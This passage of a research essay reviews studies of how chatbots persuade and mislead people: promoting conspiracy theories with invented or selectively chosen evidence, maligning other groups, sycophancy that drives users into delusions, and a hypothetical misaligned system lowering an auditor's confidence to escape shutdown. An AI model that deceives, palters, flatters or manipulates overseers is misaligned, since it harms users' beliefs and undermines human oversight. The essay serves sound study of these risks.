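| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Models arguing against a theory did not consistently change beliefs more, on average, than models arguing for it, even though a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. But in the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

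The models mostly supplied evidence, much of it invented, and answered participants' doubts. Each conversation opened with the participant's own account of the theory, so the model could start from whatever had made that person hesitate. After talking to GPT-4o, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

GPT-4o did not need to lie to persuade people. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In the conversations where it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. Costello and colleagues think it misled people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering. As with a misleadingly edited video in which every frame is genuine, checking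 the claims one at a time won't reveal the deception.

When told to argue for the theory, a fourth recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three companies' models nearly always complied with the instruction.

The participants were also less willing to repeat a conspiracy theory than to believe it. In the last experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Among participants who heard the case against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard Claude or Grok argue for the theory, the proportion rose by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. People may be more careful when their reputation is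 at stake, though nobody in the experiment had to post anything.

In the first experiment, participants' trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model had argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it had argued against. They also thought that the model promoting the theory, which agreed with something they half believed, had better arguments and was more collaborative. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the model arguing against the theory got the better ratings, so this result is less secure than the changes in belief. People who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, in either direction. If the extra trust lasted, people whom a chatbot had lied to would be slightly easier for it to persuade the next time.

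### The number of claims matters more than their accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compared possible explanations for why these conversations persuade people, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with no persuasive conversation. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

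Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two methods with a good reputation among campaigners, were less effective than the plain instruction. Moral reframing ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic questions about the listener's experience. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points on average.

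The most persuasive strategies led the models to make the largest number of checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models also became less accurate as they made more claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate.

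Falsehoods aren't necessarily more convincing than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims. A speaker who needs twenty-five supporting claims will probably run out of true ones, but a language model can keep producing them anyway. The conspiracy experiments fit this explanation. Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini and Grok and was at least as persuasive.

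In all of this, the models controlled information. They selected facts that favored one side, made some up, and left participants to weigh them as usual. A participant who knew that her chatbot was instructed to take one side could have taken that into account, as the judge does with the prosecutor.

### Competing with debaters and canvassers

A chatbot can change opinions without being better at it than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares several models with people of increasing skill. These included ordinary members of the public, the best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, could choose the issues and earned up to £1,000 in prizes. Participants did not know whether they were talking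 to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, though this may have been due to chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

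The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing faster. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a debater's length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants felt they had learned less and heard weaker arguments.

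If a listener starts at even odds and treats each claim as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, 12 claims would raise her probability to 0.76 and 37 would raise it to 0.97. But if the AI could have produced 37 claims for the other side just as easily, the number of claims is not evidence for either side. She has to judge how strong the claims are and what the AI might have left out, which is hard to do in a 14-minute conversation. Participants moved much less than this calculation implies, so they must have discounted what they read to some extent.

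Participants weren't discounting the right parts of what their partners said. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were false. They felt they had learned something just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In a separate experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give a little more money to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had talked about something non-political, and those who had talked to one of the firm's canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

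The effects on opinions also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

### False explanations and attacks on other people

The chatbots in these political experiments were arguing a case, whereas a chatbot that appears to be checking facts has a different sort of authority. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and people could revise their rating. Some participants saw only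 the verdict, and others also saw an explanation. About half rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia.

One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called this true and described a national bus tour that the organisation was supposedly launching. This detail makes the headline easier to picture, but it doesn't show that the event was real.

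A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Lowering belief in true headlines is closer to what the regime does with the pamphlet, because the system gave people a reason to dismiss something accurate they had already read. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did.

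Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. Explanations for false headlines were less convincing when their conclusions didn't follow from their premises, so people were paying some attention to the reasoning. The explanations came from GPT-3, a very old model now. Danry and colleagues measured only belief in the same statement straight afterwards, so we don't know whether anyone went on to distrust the newspaper behind a true headline.

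*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying attacks on other sources. In it, Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal, but told one to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided arguments on cards.

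In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second version's contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques, although nobody had asked the second version to use any. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means attacking another group of people.

Using more of these techniques did not make the model reliably more persuasive. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did on policy, with no clear difference between the two versions. Both also did well on investments. The second version was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned towards on supplements, perhaps because the model responds more cautiously on health topics. The effects also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a result from one place may not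 hold elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their minds in conversations where the model maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings, and less likely to in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. We would expect this if discrediting other sources makes a persuader's own claims more convincing. But the researchers didn't assign the techniques at random. A model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, or malign a group because the person has just complained about it. The researchers also tested many such associations without correcting for the number of tests, and they didn't ask whether people trusted the maligned group less the next day.

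### Belief change and responsiveness

The table sets out what each chatbot did and what the researchers measured once the conversation was over.

| Experiments | What the chatbot did | What the researchers measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Supplied true and invented evidence, answered doubts | Belief, trust in AI, willingness to share posts, belief after a correction |
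| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Supplied claims for one side | Opinion straight away and, in one experiment, a month later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Supplied claims for one side very quickly | Opinion straight away and months later, donations |
| Danry and colleagues | Gave false verdicts and reasons for them | Belief in the same statement straight away |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Argued one side, sometimes attacking others | Belief, willingness to act, use of a small bonus |

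Almost all of these measurements concern what a person believes about the topic. Suppose a chatbot raises two people's confidence in a theory from 0.5 to 0.63, so that their ratings straight after the conversation are identical. It gave the first person some facts, and persuaded the second that fact-checkers take money to deny the theory. Both then read a fact-check to which they would have given a likelihood ratio of 1/4 before the conversation. The first should fall to 0.30. The second now expects fact-checkers to deny the theory whether or not it is true, so she stays at 0.63.

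The conspiracy experiments were the only ones that gave participants contrary evidence after the persuasion. Everyone the model had tried to convince of a theory read a notice that it might have used false information. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the persuasion. The person who had become 99% sure about the aircraft was 10% sure by the end.

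These people could still change their minds. But the correction came within minutes, before they had repeated the belief to anyone or used it to judge other news. It also came with an admission that the first model might have misled them, which gave them a reason to distrust everything it had said (an undercutting defeater). A newspaper reader who comes across a critical article gets no such admission. The second model also had access to the first one's instructions and the whole conversation, so it could respond directly to what the first model had said.

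People who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below where they had started, about twice as far below as those who heard the case for it and then the correction. The first conversation may have kept influencing people after the correction, as the fake confessions did despite their warning labels. Or the second model may have been less persuasive because it rebutted particular claims instead of arguing against the theory as a whole. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to give the same rebuttal to people who had not first heard the case for the theory.

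The fading of political opinions is also indirect evidence against a strong insulating effect in those conversations. If the AI had taught people to dismiss the other side, they should have held on to their new opinions better than they did. But people may just have forgotten most of what they read.

None of these trials shows that a chatbot made people less responsive to evidence, though they don't rule out that one could. The political models had instructions to provide information and the conspiracy models to make a compelling case, but none had instructions to prepare people to resist later criticism.

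### How a chatbot could prepare someone to resist evidence

The regime's weakness is that it gives every citizen the same answer. A story about plotters will satisfy most readers of an ordinary pamphlet, but as we saw, if the pamphlet contains convincing bank records, even a citizen who is certain the plot exists should raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.71. To prevent this, the regime would have to guess in advance that records would persuade her.

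A chatbot could ask her what evidence would change her mind. Suppose she says that she would never believe an anonymous accusation but would take bank records seriously. The chatbot replies that the plotters have hired a forger, who can produce equally good records against any leader. If she believes this completely, the records will leave her at 0.2. If she only half believes it, they will take her to 0.31. Before she has seen the records, the chatbot has given her a reason to discount the one piece of evidence that would have changed her mind.

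Researchers have shown that models can do some of this. In the conspiracy experiments, models answered each person's own doubts as she raised them. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would move someone, then had the chatbot choose from at least twelve replies and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. In the DeepMind evaluation, a model attacked other people in order to persuade, at least occasionally without being instructed to.

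The rest is inference, because no trial described here had a model predict what a participant would later hear from a friend or a newspaper and warn her about it, then measured whether the warning worked. Models could probably make such predictions, since most objections to a familiar position are well known. The small benefit from personalisation is weak evidence against tailoring these warnings, because those experiments tailored the arguments for a position, and a person's age and politics are much less useful to a manipulator than knowing which evidence she would find convincing.

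An instruction to be accurate might not stop the model from discrediting a reliable source, because it could do so by paltering (misleading people with true statements), just as it promoted conspiracy theories. "Your doctor will probably tell you otherwise" may be true, and so may a list of the occasions when doctors have been wrong. A refusal like GPT-5.2's would be better protection, but a request to mention a few facts about doctors is harder to identify as manipulative than a request to promote a conspiracy theory.

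The manipulator's main obstacle is trust. Begby's warnings work only if the listener has reason to trust the person giving them, and participants in these experiments had used their chatbot for only a few minutes. The regime also has teachers and neighbours to repeat its story. Yaffe's manipulator notices when the victim begins to waver and brings her back, which nobody can do in a single conversation. A chatbot that someone uses every day might be better at gaining her trust and bringing her back when she wavers, particularly if it is sycophantic and she enjoys its company.

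### How persuasive could AI become?

People who worry about AI persuasion disagree about where the danger lies. Some think persuasive skill matters much less than who owns the systems and how many people they reach. Others expect future systems to be so persuasive that even a few conversations with one could be dangerous.

The case for scale and ownership starts with how many people a message reaches. If a campaign's chatbot moves people by 13 points but only 1% of voters talk to it, it shifts average opinion by 0.13 points. An advertisement that moves people by only half a point but reaches half of all voters shifts it by 0.25 points. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about their own results, pointing out that exposure generally varies far more than persuasiveness does. Their participants were paid to spend 14 minutes discussing politics, which few voters would do for free.

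Ownership of a model matters even when rival campaigns can rent the same one, because the company that built it can decide which positions it will argue for. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly would not promote the theories, while Claude, Gemini and Grok would. GPT-5.2's refusals favoured the truth, but another company could build a model that favoured its own interests. The censored chatbots that Pan and Xu studied already influence people by leaving things out, without arguing for anything. Ownership may spread more widely than this suggests, because the small model whose persuasive effect rose from 6 points to 9 matched a much larger commercial one.

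At human speed, the AI in the trials was about as good as a well-coached debater, and nothing in the trials suggests that it has a mysterious power over people's minds. Larger models are somewhat more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training would add only 1.6 points. At that rate, adding 10 points would take roughly two million times as much. Changes to later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. There may also be a limit to how far any method can persuade people.

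The contrary view is mainly about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might need to persuade only the few people who check its work, and the argument about attention doesn't apply to them because their job is to read what it writes. A misaligned system could also choose its own methods, while the models in these experiments mostly followed a strategy that researchers had picked, in conversations of at most ten exchanges, on topics where success would do little harm.

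The figures do not rule out this worry. By combining the most effective model, instructions and training they had tested, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a maximum effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These estimates are for systems from early 2025 that tried to change opinions on ordinary political issues through conversation alone. They should not be treated as a ceiling for a more capable system that had months to learn what a particular person finds convincing. The AI's lead over human debaters is not good evidence that there is no ceiling, because much of that lead came from typing faster.

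The sceptics have the better evidence about elections and public opinion, where a shift of a few points that mostly fades within a year is unlikely to outweigh everything else voters see. Their argument applies less well to an auditor who is 55% sure that an AI system has a serious fault and will shut it down if she is at least 50% sure. The system could avoid shutdown by lowering her confidence by 6 points, even if the effect wore off within a year. Her best protection would be evidence that the system had no part in supplying, provided the system had not already given her a reason to distrust that evidence.

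## What chatbots do to responsiveness over long use

Someone who consults a chatbot every day can bring it each doubt as it comes up, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess what they will hear later, as a persuader with only one conversation would.

Suppose a man is 90% sure that he has discovered a new branch of mathematics. Once a month a friend raises an objection that ought to halve his odds. After five objections, his odds should be

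9/1 × 1/32 = 9/32

which is a credence of 0.22. If he takes every objection to a chatbot and gets a counter-reason that fully satisfies him, he stays at 0.9. If the chatbot fails him once, he falls only to 0.82. This resembles the continuing correction that Yaffe thought indoctrination requires. Koresh could provide it only to people he could watch, but a chatbot can provide it to millions of people at once.

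The chatbot may supply counter-reasons only because its developers trained it to please, and it may have no aim like Koresh's. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It comes partly from a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use the predictions to adjust the first model. People often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the first model learns to agree.

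*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) collects several measurements of sycophancy. In one study of medical and mathematical questions, models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. In another, when users stated a wrong opinion, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

Koresh wanted his followers to believe something in particular and worked against their doubts, whereas a purely sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, whatever it is. If the man says that his friend's latest objection looks fatal, the chatbot may well agree. It therefore has less control over him than Koresh had over his followers, but it can strengthen beliefs that nobody set out to instill.

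### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of how this could happen. A user starts at even odds on some question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In this example, they are. In each round of conversation she voices an opinion chosen at random in proportion to her credence, so if her credence in "dangerous" is 0.7, she says "dangerous" seven times in ten. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, perhaps a new study and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth.

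An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making something up if necessary. She doesn't know that chatbots can be sycophantic, so she treats every reply as impartial and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Each reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more replies against vaccines than for them, her odds that they are dangerous are about 130 to 1, a probability of just over 99%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when a user becomes at least 99% confident of something false.

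The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. Users of an impartial chatbot very rarely spiralled. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users did, because the opinion they happened to voice first tended to determine where they ended up. Even one sycophantic reply in ten, on average, produced significantly more spirals than none. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often, so agreeing with users did harm beyond that caused by the false claims themselves.

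An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence. Chandra and colleagues tested a version that could report only true evidence but still chose whichever piece suited the user. The table, calculated from their assumptions, shows how likely a reply from each kind of chatbot is to support the false belief.

| What the user has just said | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic but truthful | Sycophantic and willing to invent |
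|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines are dangerous" | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1 |
| "Vaccines are safe" | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

The figure of 0.64 is the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence points to danger. When the user thinks danger and safety equally likely, she voices each opinion half the time, so 40% of the truthful sycophant's replies support the false belief in danger. That is the same share as for the impartial chatbot, and she tends to move towards the truth. But once her credence in danger passes about 0.71, more than half of the replies support it, and the chatbot tends to lead her further from the truth without telling her anything false. Three replies in favour of danger at the start are enough to raise her credence to 0.77.

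In the simulations, spirals were less common when the chatbot was truthful, but they still increased with sycophancy. Checking a chatbot's statements for accuracy would not reveal the problem, just as it would not reveal the paltering in the conspiracy experiments.

Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues told a second user exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. She didn't know how often her own chatbot was sycophantic, but she could infer this from how often it agreed with her. She spiralled far less than the first user, but she was still worse off than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues compare her to the judge who convicts despite knowing exactly what the prosecutor is doing. When more than half the replies were sycophantic, she tended to notice and stop listening. A sycophantic chatbot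 that told only the truth misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication.

The title of their paper makes the result sound more alarming for rational people than it is. The first user reasons perfectly, but from a false belief about her source, and most of the spirals depend on that belief. The second user is almost safe, because a Bayesian with accurate assumptions is wrong at most one time in a hundred when she is 99% sure. So a user who starts at even odds, and has the right expectations about how sycophantic chatbots are, can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, on average across those chatbots. Chandra and colleagues respond that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million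 people.

Real users may also work out what is happening and fail to act on it. Eugene Torres, an accountant, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

The user in the model hears only from the chatbot, which never explains anything away, and she stays responsive to evidence. If someone showed her that the chatbot had been choosing its replies to suit her, she should discard most of what it told her and return to roughly even odds. This is therefore an unusual kind of information control, in which what the chatbot leaves out depends on the user's own opinion. The model doesn't show that long use changes how people treat evidence from other sources.

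### Guessing a rule about numbers

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, which they tested on people. They assume that a sycophantic chatbot gives examples that fit whatever the user has suggested. The user thinks the examples come from the world at large, so she counts them as new evidence.

Imagine 100 people trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Each gives a credence of 0.8 to "even numbers going up by two" and 0.2 to the true rule, "any even numbers". Eighty of them suggest the first rule to the chatbot, which replies with something like 8, 10, 12. The other 20 suggest the true rule and get three random even numbers, which go up by two perhaps one time in twenty. In all, 81 people see a sequence that goes up by two. For them the odds of the false rule rise from 4 to 1 to 80 to 1, a credence of 0.99. The remaining 19 see a sequence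 that rules it out. The average credence in the false rule is

(81 × 80/81 + 19 × 0) / 100 = 0.8

As a group, they have learned nothing, but 81 of the 100 are now almost certain of something false. If the chatbot had ignored their suggestions and given everyone three random even numbers, about 95 would have discovered their mistake.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to find this rule with the help of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. They saw 2, 4, 6, stated a hypothesis and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. They then did the same for two more sequences. Batista and Griffiths varied how the model chose the sequences. The table shows four of the five versions.

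| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, in the last row, did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. They also lost most of their confidence, which was the right response for anyone whose first guess proved wrong.

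In the fifth version, the model had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but none about which numbers to show. There, 11.8% of people found the rule, so praise by itself may do less damage than the choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths also point out that the ordinary chatbot may have taken a stated hypothesis as a request for examples that fit, rather than trying to please anyone. A person who asked for help with a guess would get the same misleading sequences in either case.

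The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences is too large to be due to chance. The smaller differences in discovery are less certain, and more people dropped out of the random group than out of the others. The task took about five minutes, and nobody cared much about the answer. Participants who saw contrary evidence responded to it, so the experiment supports the view that sycophancy works by biasing the selection of evidence, and gives no sign that it damaged their judgement.

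Other experiments have used topics that people do care about. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average" afterwards. They considered the sycophantic replies better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

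In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict with someone by 28% in hypothetical conversations and by 10% in live ones. It also made them surer that they were in the right, particularly if they already had a favourable view of AI. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it.

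This matters for responsiveness because the other person in a quarrel is often the best source of evidence that one is wrong. Someone who doesn't make up with her sister won't hear her sister's side, and she may ask the chatbot about the next quarrel too. But the experiments measured people's intentions after a short exchange and did not follow them long enough to see whether they lost touch with anyone.

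### A million and a half conversations with Claude

To find out how often such things happen outside the laboratory, we need records of ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

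Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. They rated the potential to distort beliefs from none, where the chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings, to severe, where it confirms a delusion or gives made-up information. Users' value judgements were at risk when they asked the chatbot to decide what was right, and their actions were at risk when they handed over decisions or had it write their personal messages.

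Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a cautious figure for a large chatbot, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

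In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because people who are harmed may never go back and tell the chatbot.

These rates come from other Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rater that called every conversation mild would have been within one level on everything except the severe cases. When a harm is as rare as one in 1,300, even occasional false alarms can make up a large share of the cases flagged. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their figures as precise.

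The chatbot put users' beliefs at risk mainly by endorsing what they already thought. It rarely made things up. Most users built on each endorsement, few checked it, and most of these conversations became more extreme as they went on. In one group of conversations, users suspected that family members, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and the chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Users went on to develop theories in which all evidence confirmed the plot, which left them in much the same position as the citizen who was certain of the plotters.

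In another group, users asked about their partners, and the chatbot called the partners "toxic", "manipulative" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. A user who accepts such a verdict has an undercutting defeater for almost anything her partner says next, including any complaint that she spends too much time talking to a chatbot. The verdict may be true, and a friend who said the same about an abusive husband might help her greatly. Sharma and colleagues could not check whether the verdicts were true because they had only the conversations.

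Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values gave fewer thumbs up, often because they regretted a message it had written for them. A user soon sees the effect of sending a bad message, but feels that she has learned something when she adopts a false belief.

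A company that trained its chatbot directly on such ratings would therefore reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts human preferences, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it score up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Although users favoured disempowering answers, choosing the replies the model scored highest did little to change how common those answers were.

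The share of rated conversations with potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. New models, a change in who leaves ratings, or users' greater willingness to confide in a chatbot could explain the rise.

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, which is the main gap in their evidence on long use. They could see users become more extreme within one conversation, but they couldn't tell whether the same people became harder to persuade over several months.

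### People who became deluded

The longest records come from people who were badly harmed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, many found through a support group. Some had talked to chatbots for more than two years, mostly to OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half discussed theories such as faster-than-light travel, and a similar share discussed the chatbot's supposed consciousness. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

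Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't change, so a delusion is an extreme loss of responsiveness. Moore and colleagues had few medical details and no official diagnoses, so they looked for messages in which someone expressed belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. On average, 15.5% of a user's messages expressed such a belief.

They used a Google model to label all the messages with 28 codes. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. On average, 37.5% of a chatbot's messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at a similar point. This is a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to write such messages.

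One code is directly relevant to explaining away. It covers messages in which the chatbot dismisses credible evidence or makes excuses for it. The Google model applied this code 6,145 times, but that count is unreliable. Moore and colleagues had people check 20 messages, half of which the model had picked out as examples, and the majority of raters did not accept a single one. Many of the supposed examples didn't mention any contrary evidence.

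Individual cases are more convincing, because the researchers read them. One user had an idea for factoring numbers, and a first trial failed to produce a factor. The chatbot replied that this didn't make the idea wrong, since they were still in the first phase of verification. That reply might be reasonable once, but if the chatbot gave it after every failed trial, no failure could ever count against the idea, much as blaming saboteurs protected the leader's farming plan.

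Another user, discussing whether AI is conscious, cited articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence that it is not. The chatbot dismissed all of it. It also persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had found something others had worked hard to suppress. The chatbot thus used the regime's whole method, explaining away the evidence the user already had and alleging a conspiracy that would discredit any later evidence.

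Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who came forward because of the harm they suffered, so the sample can't show how common such cases are. They also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Some of the 19 might have become deluded even without a chatbot. Many came from a support group for people harmed in this way, which suggests that at least some had since changed their minds. If so, they had not permanently lost their responsiveness to evidence, and it would be useful to know what restored it.

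Journalists and lawyers have described other cases. Torres had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025, according to reporting that Chandra and colleagues cite. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, who might have told him otherwise. The Human Line Project, which supports people in this position, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote.

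In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. The complaints are one side's claims, not independent evidence that a chatbot turned anyone against their family or caused a delusion. The lawsuits could still lead to better evidence if courts order companies to produce complete logs, which would show what users asked for as well as what the chatbot replied.

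### Can a chatbot manipulate without meaning to?

Koresh knew what he was doing when he reassured a wavering follower. Manipulation seems to require an intention, so it is much less clear that a chatbot trained to please can manipulate anyone.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) sets out four things to look for in a system's behavior: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing them would help it do better at what its developers trained it to do. For example, a video recommender may do better if its users become more predictable. Researchers can look for such incentives by diagramming what affects the system's reward and checking whether changing the user can increase it.

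In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Franklin, Tomei and Gorman discuss a definition of intent that can be applied to a machine without asking about its inner life. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This separates purposeful manipulation from influence that is only a side effect. The three are more doubtful that manipulation must be covert, because a guilt trip can work even when its target can see what is happening.

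The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model only partly meets these four criteria. It has an incentive if its developers rewarded it for users' approval. It chooses each reply for its effect on the user's credence in what she has just said, so by the planning definition it intends to validate her. But it does not plan what she ends up believing, and would have led her to the truth just as readily. Its influence is hidden from the first user but not from the second. Whether it does harm depends on which opinion the user happened to voice early in the conversation.

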